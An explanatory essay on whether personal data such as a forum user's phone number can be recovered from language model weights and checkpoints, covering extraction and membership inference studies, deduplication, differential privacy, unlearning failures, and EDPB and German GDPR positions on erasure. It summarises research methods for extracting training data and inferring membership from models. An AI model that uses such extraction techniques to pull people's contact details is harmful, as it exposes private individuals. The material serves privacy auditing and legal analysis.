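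The prompt has to include Marta's name because a model that outputs 555 0142 in a list of random phone numbers has not revealed whose number it is. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines personal data in a model as an association between a person, a property and a value that someone can recover from the model.

Membership inference tests only whether the post was in the training data. The standard method is to measure how well the model predicts each text and assume that the texts it predicts best were in its training set. A positive result doesn't mean that anyone can recover the content. In some runs, Morris and colleagues could identify training examples with a score of 0.97 out of 1 but could extract none of them.

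Membership inference also works badly on large models. According to the formula Morris and colleagues fitted to their results, the score drops to 0.5, no better than guessing, for models that train on more than about 100 tokens per weight. The model with 8 billion weights in their example trained on almost 1,900 tokens per weight. This is strong evidence against relying on the simple test for an average example, but weaker evidence against using it for a text that appeared hundreds of times.

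A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt. In the 2025 study, 50-token prompts recovered about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, while 800-token prompts recovered nearly 80%. Someone who has the whole forum thread can therefore run a better test for Marta's number than someone who knows only her name.

A test can also miss memorized text if the tester stops too soon. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than guessing could explain, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10^-21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand per second is almost seven times the age of the universe. They propose using the term "extractable memorization" only for text that a realistic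 number of attempts would produce. This distinction matters for a deletion request because a better method may extract text that another cannot. They note that one search technique reaches some low-probability passages with about as much work as drawing 20 samples.

### Phone numbers and e-mail addresses

The results for books don't apply directly to personal data, which is shorter and usually less repeated. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) manually checked 483 e-mail addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in the Pile, a public training dataset. They gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and even one with 160 million weights reproduced 2.7%.

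The larger model reproduced almost 20% of the e-mail addresses but only 3.28% of US phone numbers without a country code and 4.94% of those with one. The phone number percentages imply 2 of 61 and 4 of 81 numbers, too few for a precise estimate. Subramani and colleagues also did not run the same test on phone numbers from outside the training data, so some of the matches may be guesses.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that when models appear to recall personal information, they are mostly completing it from clues in the prompt. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each address or number the prompt already contained. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08% of e-mail addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. When it completed a phone number correctly, the prompt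 already contained 85% of the answer on average by their measure, compared with 18% when it failed. Often the prompt included a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. When they excluded prompts with strong clues, recovery fell to almost zero in every language. Eight membership inference methods did little better than chance.

This is a serious objection to studies that count every match as a leak, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, since the models were older and had low recovery rates even before the exclusions. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with no clues in the prompt, in which GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, received 5,000 blank e-mail headers. Its replies contained on average 374 different addresses from the Enron e-mails, a public archive of the bankrupt energy company's correspondence that was in the training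 data. Some of these may also be guesses, since company addresses often combine a first and last name, but a blank header provides neither the names nor the company.

Models can reveal training data even when prompted in a language the original text never appeared in. Nazare and colleagues took English web pages containing e-mail addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles and translated the surrounding text into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The translations drew out some of the same details as the English text, especially from models with stronger multilingual abilities. Rewording the text affected recovery more than translating it did, and recovery fell sharply when the original wording was lost, even if the prompt stayed in English.

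Together, these studies suggest that a large model probably hasn't kept a phone number that appeared in two forum posts. They don't support the same conclusion for a number that appeared on hundreds of pages. A low average rate can also still affect many people. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, written for a consultation by Germany's federal data protection authority, the privacy researcher Ted points out that failing to protect 0.01% of the people in a web-scale dataset would put half a million people at risk. He also argues that audits can only establish a minimum, because extraction methods keep improving.

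### Deduplication and differential privacy

A developer can reduce memorisation by removing repeated texts from the data before training, so that the model trains on each text fewer times. Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate from a web dataset and found that, with enough training data, their models completed training texts no more often than texts they had never seen. The completions that still looked like extraction were the result of good prediction. This is the best evidence that a model can train on a text without storing it in recoverable form, although it comes from small models and 64-token sequences.

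Real datasets are harder to clean. The forum reply quotes Marta's number inside a different sentence, so a program that looks for identical posts will keep both. Near-duplicates like these are a reason to be cautious about experiments in which models seem to reproduce text they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues argue that such studies, including one by Morris and colleagues, don't properly account for near-duplicates.

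Training with differential privacy limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total for the batch. This guarantees that adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. The guarantee weakens when the same information appears in more than one example. Marta's number appears in two, so her factor is e^2, or about 7.4. For a number in a hundred examples, the factor would be e^100, which is too large to provide any useful protection.

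The noise also makes the model worse, and the extra computation is expensive. Ted considers differential privacy workable for fine-tuning on a small, well-understood dataset but not for initial training on web data. So the instrument marketplace could reasonably use it for its adapter, treating all of a customer's messages as one example. The developer of the base model would struggle to do the same, partly because it can't tell which of its billions of pages concern the same person.

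### Unlearning after training

If the weights already contain Marta's number, the developer can retrain without her data or try to change the existing weights. Retraining removes her data's influence, since the new weights come from a run that never used it. Replaying part of a run from a clean checkpoint can achieve the same thing if the developer has the right records. Changing the existing weights, called approximate unlearning, takes much less compute. One simple method computes the gradient for "call Marta Keller on 555 0142" and moves the weights in the opposite direction from a normal training step until the model no longer gives that answer.

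That suppresses one output, but it doesn't give the weights the values they would have had without the post, and other prompts may still produce the same number. Graßhoff and colleagues note that approximate methods can leave residual effects, have no standard means of verification, and may degrade the model as the developer removes more data. Filters that block certain prompts or answers are weaker still because they don't change the weights.

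Editing a model to change a fact can leave the old fact retrievable through other prompts. In a small demonstration in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) edited GPT-J to give a different name for the US president. The model gave the new name when asked directly, but a related prompt still produced the old one. Similarly, Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact deleted in English typically survived in Spanish or Chinese. A developer that tests its unlearning only with the original English sentence could easily miss what remains.

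Further training can also bring back text that a model had stopped producing. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had been trained to behave as assistants and not to recite books. Books were highly extractable from the original version of Llama 3.1 405B. In the assistant version, extraction fell almost to chance, but fine-tuning on one author's novels brought back most of the memorised text of other authors' books. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories had much less effect, which suggests that the new training reactivated old memories instead of simply switching off a refusal.

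The experiment shows that a model can stop producing a text while its weights still retain the text. An unlearning method that only changes the model's output is vulnerable to the same reversal. The experiment doesn't show that every unlearning method will fail, because those developers had not tried to unlearn the books.

Compression poses a separate problem because it can undo unlearning. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and the compressed format rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the change is lost. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantising unlearned models could restore much of the supposedly forgotten content. A developer should therefore test the compressed versions it distributes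 as well as the uncompressed weights.

Even perfect removal of a post might not achieve what Marta wants, because a model may still infer a fact about her from other texts. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn policymakers against treating data removal and output suppression as substitutes. Suppressing Marta's number has some value because it protects her from ordinary users, but someone with the weights and a better extraction method could still recover it. Ted recommends training models to treat people who have requested erasure as though they had never been in the data, but admits this will be imperfect.

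### Why weights can't prove that data was never used

Suppose the developer says it has retrained the model without Marta's post and gives an inspector the new weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so the inspector can't confirm the developer's claim from the weights alone.

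Suppose a training batch contains two texts. If Marta's post calls for a change of +0.3 to some weight and the other text calls for +0.1, the average is +0.2. Two different texts that each call for +0.2 would produce the same update, so no one can tell from the weight which pair was used. Matching billions of weights is far harder than matching one, but the possibility undermines any definition of unlearning based only on the final weights. Under such a definition, a developer could claim to have unlearned the post without changing the model, by pointing to a dataset without the post that could have produced the same weights.

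A developer can't rely on this argument if its model readily completes Marta's name with her number and gives invented numbers almost no probability. Her data is then recoverable, even if another dataset could in theory have produced the same weights. But when every extraction attempt fails, an inspector can't tell from the weights whether the run used her post. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed, so the inspector would have to examine how the developer produced the weights.

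## When European regulators treat a model as personal data

An inspector can't tell from the weights whether a training run used Marta's post, but her claim under the GDPR may not depend on that. European regulators ask whether someone could realistically get information about her out of the file. Their reasoning has two steps:

1. If someone can obtain information about an identifiable person from an artifact by means reasonably likely to be used, the artifact is not anonymous.
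2. If the artifact is not anonymous, the right to erasure can apply to it.

The main dispute over the first step is whether a language model can ever meet its condition, and one German authority argued that it can't. At the second step, a right that can apply to a file may still fail in a particular case, or may require less than deletion.

### What counts as a model

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which Europe's data protection authorities coordinate their work, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The national authorities had no common position. That December, the board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each one separately.

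The EDPB took its definition of a model from the Irish request. It defines a model as the product of applying training to a set of data, and includes models "intended to undergo further training". The opinion never discusses checkpoints, but one saved halfway through a run fits this definition, since it is a product of training and the developer intends to train it further. The optimizer state fits less well, because the EDPB's description of a simple neural network includes the layers, the weights and the functions between layers, but not the running averages that the training algorithm maintains.

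The GDPR applies to personal data in any kind of file, so it would cover personal data in a checkpoint even if the opinion doesn't. The opinion might not cover checkpoints because the Irish authority asked only about "the final AI model".

Models designed to supply personal data immediately fail the test for anonymity. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about specific people from its training data. If the instrument marketplace trained its adapter to give out sellers' phone numbers, the adapter would also fail.

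Most language models are not designed to provide personal data, but the EDPB considers that such data may remain "absorbed" in their parameters as mathematical objects from which someone could obtain the original information. Information can relate to a person even if only software can extract it, so weights that people can't read may still contain personal data.

### The two-part test

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both "insignificant": that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person whose data the developer used in training.

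The first part matters because many protections, such as output filters, work only against queries. The EDPB acknowledges that these measures may not reduce the risk of direct extraction, and wants authorities to also consider direct access to the model.

A means counts if the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model, is reasonably likely to use it. Authorities should consider the training data and procedure, who has access to the model, what other information those people could get, the cost and time involved, and the technology available now and in the foreseeable future.

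The words "for every person" make the test hard to pass. Subramani and colleagues got a model to complete 13.6% of the contact details they tested, so a similar model trained on unfiltered web pages will almost certainly fail for somebody. But Marta's right to erasure depends on whether the model contains her own personal data, and a failure for somebody wouldn't show that it contains her number.

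The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", but it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If an authority can't confirm from the developer's documents that effective measures made the model anonymous, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. Failed extraction attempts are therefore weak evidence, which is a problem for a developer claiming that its model is anonymous, as it would be for an inspector trying to prove that data is present.

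Ideally, the documents should also include the ratio of training data to parameters, although a high ratio is little reassurance that the model hasn't memorized a phone number that appeared on hundreds of pages.

### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information reached the opposite conclusion. The discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argues that storing a language model cannot amount to processing personal data. On this view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the model behind it. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

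The commissioner's first reason is that tokens and the statistical relationships between them lack a deliberate link to one person. A tokeniser splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, a model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about Mia. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the commissioner argued that each of these does have a deliberate link to one person.

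This argument would also imply that the tokenised cache from Marta's training run doesn't contain her advertisement, since the cache consists of the same kind of fragments. It plainly does contain the advertisement, because the fragments are in the right order. A model that gives a high probability to each correct token in turn has retained the order too. The commissioner answered a similar comparison with encryption by pointing out that no key restores the complete training data from a model. That is correct, and the capacity measurements of Morris and colleagues explain why. But the EDPB's test doesn't require the complete training data to be recoverable, since one person's phone number is enough.

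The second reason is that extracting personal data from a model may be illegal or take disproportionate effort, and under the Court of Justice's case law, a means of identification doesn't count in either case. The Hamburg commissioner argued that models mostly reproduce training data under targeted attacks, which might be illegal under German law. The commissioner also argued that these attacks require expertise, that confirming a match requires access to the original data, and that an apparent match could be a coincidence.

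The false positives measured by Cooper and colleagues confirm the point about coincidence. The point about effort is weaker than it was, because in 2025 Ahmed and colleagues recovered three quarters of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro for $2.44 without circumventing any safeguards. A famous novel is much easier to extract than a private phone number, but nobody can now assume that extraction is always too expensive.

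Hamburg's commissioner may since have abandoned this view. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI* cites two independent sources who reported that the commissioner expressly did so at a court hearing in Cologne in 2025, in a case where the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW tried to stop Meta from training on its users' posts. Their accounts make a change of position likely, but they are weaker evidence than a published retraction would be.

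In summer 2025, Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, consulted companies, researchers and others about personal data in language models. Ted wrote his answers for this consultation. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, two of the authority's officials, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), evaluated 30 responses, more than half of them from businesses. One sixth still considered language models always anonymous, a view the officials noted contradicts the EDPB's opinion. Another sixth considered them never anonymous, and two thirds wanted the risk assessed case by case.

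Pesch supports the EDPB but thinks a model may be anonymous even if someone can extract training data from it, provided the effort involved makes identification unlikely in practice. For public general-purpose models, however, she considers it highly likely or even certain that someone will identify some of the people in the training data, because researchers constantly try to extract personal data from these models and succeed.

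### The same file in different hands

The Court of Justice gave this kind of contextual assessment more weight in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by one bank's failure. It replaced their names with codes before sending the comments to a consultancy, and only the SRB could match the codes to the people. The court accepted that the same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another.

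That didn't free the SRB from its own duties. It argued that it didn't have to tell people about the consultancy if the comments were anonymous in the consultancy's hands. The court rejected this because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB adopted these guidelines in July 2026 as a draft for consultation, and they explain what the judgment means for other holders. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

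The table applies the draft's rules to a checkpoint from which the developer can extract Marta's number.

| Holder of the checkpoint | Whose means count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own | Personal data |
| Cloud provider storing it on the developer's instructions | The developer's | Personal data, even if the provider's own staff couldn't extract anything |
| Independent company that receives a copy | Its own, and those of anyone it is likely to pass the file to | Depends on what they could extract |
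| Thief | The thief's own | Depends on the thief's skill and other information |

The third row matters most for models that a company plans to release. Under the draft, if a company is reasonably likely to pass on data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data indirectly becomes personal for that company too. A company that is about to publish a model's weights therefore can't rely on its own inability to extract data from the model.

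Who holds the data probably matters less for weights than it did for the SRB's comments. The consultancy lacked the key that connected codes to names, which the SRB could keep. Anyone with a complete set of weights needs only a suitable prompt to recover any personal data they contain. The result could differ between holders if the prompt requires information that only one of them has, such as the rest of a deleted forum thread, or if one has only a single piece of a sharded checkpoint, which can't generate text without the others. Encryption alone doesn't make a file anonymous for anyone who has the key or could reasonably get it.

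The EDPB also proposes a test for whether a conclusion drawn from a file depends on a particular person's data. Let *D* be the original dataset, *D′* the same dataset without Marta's data, and *A* the process that turns a dataset into the file, here training. If *A(D)* and *A(D′)* support a conclusion about Marta equally well, the conclusion comes from knowledge about people in general. For example, both models might guess from her name that she speaks German. If only *A(D)* completes "call Marta Keller on" with her number, the model's answer depends on her post.

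For a large model, producing *A(D′)* would mean repeating the entire training run. Comparing the model with a clean checkpoint takes less compute, but the comparison is imperfect because the later model has also learned from a lot of other data. If the clean checkpoint gives her number the same probability as any other, and the next checkpoint gives it a much higher one, her post or the reply is the obvious explanation.

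Under the draft's test, data that influences a model doesn't necessarily make the model personal data. Leaving out Marta's post may slightly change every weight, but the test is whether someone can draw a conclusion about her from the file that they couldn't draw without her data. If her post only makes the model marginally better at writing advertisements, the model isn't her personal data.

Membership inference is a harder case. In the draft's example, someone can work out that Alex's data is in a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club, and therefore that Alex is a member. Learning that Marta's post was among trillions of tokens from the web reveals little about her, but learning that her message was among the 20,000 used for the marketplace's adapter reveals that she contacted the company. A successful membership test could therefore make the adapter personal data even if nobody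 can extract her number from it.

The draft also supports part of Hamburg's argument about coincidence. In one of its examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of the many inferred salaries is correct, so the method doesn't count as effective. The same would apply if a model produced a thousand different phone numbers for Marta and the user had no way to choose between them. But a user with a short list could call each number to find the right one.

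The Digital Omnibus negotiations could still change the definition of personal data. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) mentions a proposal to write parts of the SRB judgment into law. Even if the definition stays the same, whether something counts as personal data will still depend on who holds it, because that judgment interprets existing law.

### Applying the test to an internal checkpoint

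Suppose the developer saved a checkpoint at batch 91,000, shortly after the run used Marta's original post at batch 90,000. Forty engineers can open it, and nobody outside the company has ever had a copy. The EDPB says an authority may reach different conclusions about a public model and an internal one that only employees can access, but it doesn't treat internal models as anonymous by default.

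There are far fewer potential attackers, but the engineers have the weights without any output filter, and may also have the corpus, the manifest and earlier checkpoints for comparison. They could score Marta's real number against 999 invented ones by running about 20 tokens through the model for each. At two operations per weight per token, this takes roughly 3 × 10^14 operations, or a few seconds on a modern GPU. The test needs too little compute for that to make it a disproportionate effort.

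The EDPB's 2026 draft warns against relying on a lack of motivation to identify someone, because motives change and people can be identified by accident. Even if the developer's engineers have no reason to look for Marta's number, one of them might log it while checking the model for memorisation.

Access by outsiders also matters, though the draft is not entirely consistent about it. If data has appropriate security controls, the draft treats access as reasonably likely only for authorised users. Yet in a later example, a research institute with state-of-the-art security still counts hackers and accidental recipients among the people who might get its data over a long period. The example seems the better guide for a checkpoint that will be archived for years. The draft also recommends reassessing anonymous data periodically, since it can become personal again as extraction methods improve.

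The developer can't rely on tests of its finished model to assess earlier checkpoints either. The experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that training a model to be an assistant can hide text that its weights retain, so a checkpoint from before that stage may readily produce text that the released model doesn't. That checkpoint needs its own assessment, or the developer at least needs a good reason to assess it together with a similar one.

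If the engineers' test singles out Marta's number, the checkpoint contains her personal data, even if few people can open it. If thorough tests find nothing, the developer has a better argument that the checkpoint doesn't contain her data than it would for a published model, because access is limited and the developer doesn't have to anticipate every method that strangers might try. A clean checkpoint contains none of Marta's data, so she has nothing in it to erase. It probably contains other people's data, so the GDPR still applies to the file.

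### From personal data to a duty to erase

Even if the weights contain Marta's number, she needs one of the grounds for erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, and the developer has to find her data. Article 11 limits how far it must go to do so. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) explain that a company that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes doesn't have to keep extra information just to answer their requests. It can decline an erasure request on this basis unless the person provides enough information to identify herself. Marta would therefore probably have to send the developer the number she wants erased, ideally with the address of the forum thread.

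In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB suggested voluntary measures that would help Marta. A developer could let people report memorised data along with the prompt that produced it, then reproduce the result and assess whether unlearning would work. It could also wait a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it. During that period, erasing Marta's post would involve only the raw page, the filtered corpus and perhaps a cache. A developer could also offer erasure to people who have none of the grounds in Article 17. These measures can help a company show that it has a legitimate interest in training on people's data. Private companies usually rely on this legal ground when they scrape the web, and it requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people concerned.

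In its draft scraping guidelines, also from July 2026, the EDPB acknowledges that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". It includes this among the consequences for people that a company must consider before it scrapes. The more serious those consequences are, the less likely the company is to have a valid legitimate interest, so the difficulty of deletion counts against the developer when it decides whether it may train on the data.

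France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, takes the position that the high cost of retraining can justify refusing to erase data from a model. This is practical, since few people would think it reasonable to spend millions of euros removing one phone number. But Article 17 of the GDPR does not list cost among its exceptions, so the refusal has to rest on a more general principle of proportionality. The position also rewards developers that make deletion expensive. A company that kept a clean checkpoint and a manifest may be able to replay only part of its run, which gives it a weaker case for refusing than a company that kept neither and would have to start again.

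Cost also isn't a reason to keep every artifact. Retraining the final weights may cost millions, but deleting the checkpoint from batch 91,000 costs almost nothing, and removing the post from the corpus costs little more. A developer with a good reason not to retrain would still need a separate reason to keep an old checkpoint that contains Marta's number.

The EDPB's draft sets out a more detailed sequence of duties, but only for special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. If Marta had written that she was selling the cello because of arthritis, her post would have contained health data, which the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing without a specific exemption. The draft covers a developer that collected such data unintentionally despite filtering its sources. The developer must delete the data from its datasets as soon as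 it identifies it, including after a plausible request from the person concerned. During development, it must test the model and make the data difficult to extract. If the data still appears in an answer after release, the developer must immediately block it, for example with a stronger filter. In the longer term, it should also consider unlearning. If unlearning methods can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data, the EDPB would accept them as an alternative to output filters or retraining.

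This approach comes from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applied to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The draft doesn't establish that a filter satisfies Article 17. A developer could reasonably argue from proportionality that if a filter is acceptable for Marta's arthritis until better methods exist, it must be acceptable for her phone number. But the judgment concerned how a prohibition applies to a search engine, and the EDPB limits its use to similar activities. Under the EDPB's own two-part test, the number may still be in the weights after the filter has blocked it.

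Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the draft's openness about what developers can't know or undo, but argues that the EDPB doesn't always adjust its requirements to those limits. The duties for sensitive data are a partial exception, since they require developers to delete the data from datasets immediately but only to consider unlearning. The draft offers no comparable sequence for ordinary data like Marta's phone number.

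Most respondents to the German consultation also preferred to act outside the weights. Bortnikov and Gosten report that 76% of the answers on people's rights favoured system-level measures, such as output filters, and only 4% considered unlearning applicable. Another 16% said they couldn't determine whether a person's data was affected, and 4% wanted changes to the law. These percentages would fit 25 answers, in which case only one respondent considered unlearning applicable. Some respondents described filters as treating the symptoms. The results show what companies and other organisations considered practical in 2025, which is useful for judging proportionality but doesn't determine what the GDPR requires.

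Pesch argues that removing data from a language model is laborious but not impossible. However, she cites research suggesting that removing one person's data can make other people's data easier to extract, so she thinks a filter may sometimes be the appropriate way to protect the person who requested deletion. Her reason for leaving the weights unchanged is therefore other people's privacy, rather than the developer's costs, which are the CNIL's reason.

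### What a supervisory authority can order

The EDPB confirms that a supervisory authority can order erasure without a request from Marta if it finds that a developer processed personal data unlawfully. The authority can also impose a fine or temporarily restrict the processing. An erasure order may cover the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, where this isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both.

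Any such order must be proportionate. The authority may consider the risks to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of personal data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could correct the problem by retraining. Destroying a large model would be hard to justify over one stray advertisement, but might be justified if the training corpus consisted mostly of unlawfully collected medical records. The authority can therefore explicitly consider cost, whereas Article 17 doesn't mention cost as a reason for refusing an individual's request.

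The EDPB considers three scenarios for a model that was trained unlawfully. The consequences for the model depend on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data.

In the first scenario, a company unlawfully trains a model that retains personal data, then uses the model itself. If an authority orders the company to delete the data, the company can't keep processing that data by running the model. Without such an order, the authority has to assess whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. A company relying on legitimate interest has a weaker case if it obtained the data unlawfully, partly because people wouldn't expect it to keep using the data.

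In the second scenario, another company uses the model. Under Hamburg's 2024 paper, that company could have ignored violations committed during training. The EDPB instead expects it to check, in proportion to the risk, where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The developer may also have to notify the company of any erasure. A small business that builds a customer service bot on someone else's model doesn't have to repeat the developer's entire legal analysis, but it can't ignore a published decision that the training was unlawful.

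In the third scenario, the developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone puts it into use. The EDPB holds that the GDPR then doesn't apply to the model's operation, provided the developer can demonstrate the anonymity and the operation involves no other personal data. The company can keep running the model, although the authority can still take action over the unlawful training.

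In the third scenario, an archived checkpoint can fall under the GDPR even when the released model does not. Suppose the developer removes all personal data from the final weights but keeps the checkpoint from batch 91,000, from which its engineers can still extract Marta's number. An authority could order the developer to delete the checkpoint and still allow the released model to stay in service.

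## Intermediate checkpoints and successive versions

An authority that orders a developer to delete the checkpoint from batch 91,000 would also have to consider the ones from batches 92,000 and 93,000, and any earlier one that already contained Marta's number. If the developer later updates its model, the authority would have to consider each new version too.

Checkpoints, releases, backups and fine-tuned models differ more in purpose than in content. A checkpoint lets the developer resume or examine a run. A release is a version offered to other people, often the last checkpoint without its optimizer state. A backup is a spare copy of any file. A fine-tuned model usually serves a narrower task. The same weights can be in a checkpoint archive, a public release and a backup, so deleting one copy may leave the other two.

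Recovering from a crash requires only the latest few checkpoints, but developers have reasons to keep others for longer. One is that earlier checkpoints can correctly answer some questions that the last one gets wrong. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that this happened with between 6.4% and 56.1% of benchmark questions during fine-tuning. It proposes drawing answers from several checkpoints, which would put old ones back into use. Companies also keep earlier versions for debugging, auditing and returning to an old model if the new one has problems, according to *TRACE* (2026), a study of what such versions leak. Researchers use checkpoints to study how a model learns.

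### Clean and affected checkpoints

Suppose a run saves 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and first uses a record 40% of the way through. About 40 checkpoints are clean, and the other 60 may carry the record's influence. Checkpoint 40 falls on the boundary and is clean only if the program saved it before processing the batch with the record. The later checkpoints may not contain anything recoverable, but the developer can't rule them out by date alone.

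When data appears more than once in a run, only checkpoints saved before the earliest copy are clean. If Marta's run had 100,000 batches and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000, the reply in batch 200 would leave no clean checkpoints, compared with 89 if only her original post counted.

Many runs also go through some or all of their data more than once, and each full pass is an epoch. If the run in the first example makes two passes in the same order, the record first comes up 20% of the way through the run instead of 40%, leaving 20 clean checkpoints and 80 affected ones. No checkpoint after the first pass is clean for any record. Pythia, for example, trained for 143,000 steps and covered its data about one and a half times. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the checkpoint from step 97,000, shortly before the first pass ended, to compare examples Pythia had trained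 on with ones it hadn't.

Training reaches each person's data at a different point. If 99 people ask for deletion and their records are scattered at random through a single pass, the earliest record comes up on average 1% of the way through, so only about one checkpoint in 100 would have been saved before any of their data was used.

A developer that returned to a clean checkpoint would also have to continue training from it, without the record, before it had a finished model to release. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken 20 billion and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with separate models trained on only those amounts. The checkpoints consistently did worse because they had not reached the phase of ever smaller weight changes that normally ends a full run.

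### What the final model has forgotten

Further training can make a model less likely to reproduce text it has already learned, which researchers call forgetting. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) reports forgetting in standard image, speech and language models, but also shows that a model can, in the worst case, memorise an example forever.

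*Hubble* tested how the timing of the planted texts affected memorisation in models with 1 billion weights. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them, although intermediate checkpoints showed that it had learned and then lost them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the final model retained more than if they had been spread over the whole run. *Hubble* therefore recommends putting sensitive data early in training. This helps protect the released model, but it means that nearly every checkpoint has been trained on the sensitive data, and the early ones may still hold text that the released model has lost. A developer that follows this recommendation should also delete those checkpoints.

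Developers can't rely on further training to make a model forget data, so they still need to test for it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied sequences that the Pythia models had memorised by the end of training. By step 10,000, the model with 1 billion weights correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in these sequences. Other training data kept overwriting the sequences that appeared more than five times, which seem to have survived through repetition. Rare sequences met much less interference and could persist without repetition. The study used only 32 sequences of each kind, chosen because the final model had memorised them, so it can't show how many others the model learned and then forgot.

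Text that has stopped being extractable can become extractable again. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia passages with e-mail addresses inserted, each appearing once, and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the training. Some addresses were extractable at one checkpoint, not at the next, and then again later. Others became extractable only long after the model had trained on them, usually because later text contained similar names. When the researchers removed that later text and repeated the training, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped being extractable. In the same way, a batch full of other people named Keller could make Marta's number extractable. Her number may therefore be extractable from the checkpoint at batch 91,000, not from the one at 95,000, and again from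 the one at 99,000.

### Membership inference from a series of checkpoints

Membership inference has the same weakness on a single checkpoint as on finished weights. Wang and colleagues tried six standard methods on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and all scored between 0.487 and 0.513, where random guessing would score 0.5.

A series of checkpoints provides more evidence because it shows when the model's predictions of a text improved. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) introduced the approach of tracking an example's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, over the course of training. This outperformed earlier methods when false positives had to be rare. The attacker in that study had no checkpoints, so they approximated the changes in loss by training another model on the target's outputs. Someone with the real checkpoints could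 measure those changes directly. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses an early checkpoint to estimate how the model would score similar texts before memorising anything. It notes that this takes an internal auditor essentially no extra effort, but that access to such a checkpoint is a strong assumption for an outsider.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful measurement of how well comparing two models reveals which documents only one of them was trained on. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the official pre-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced a small part of the data with 7,814 new documents. They then compared the resulting model with the original, which had not been trained on those documents. The comparison scored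 a document used once above an unused one about 77% of the time. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, it identified only 3.8% of those used once. Scientific papers had to appear between four and eight times before the method identified most of them.

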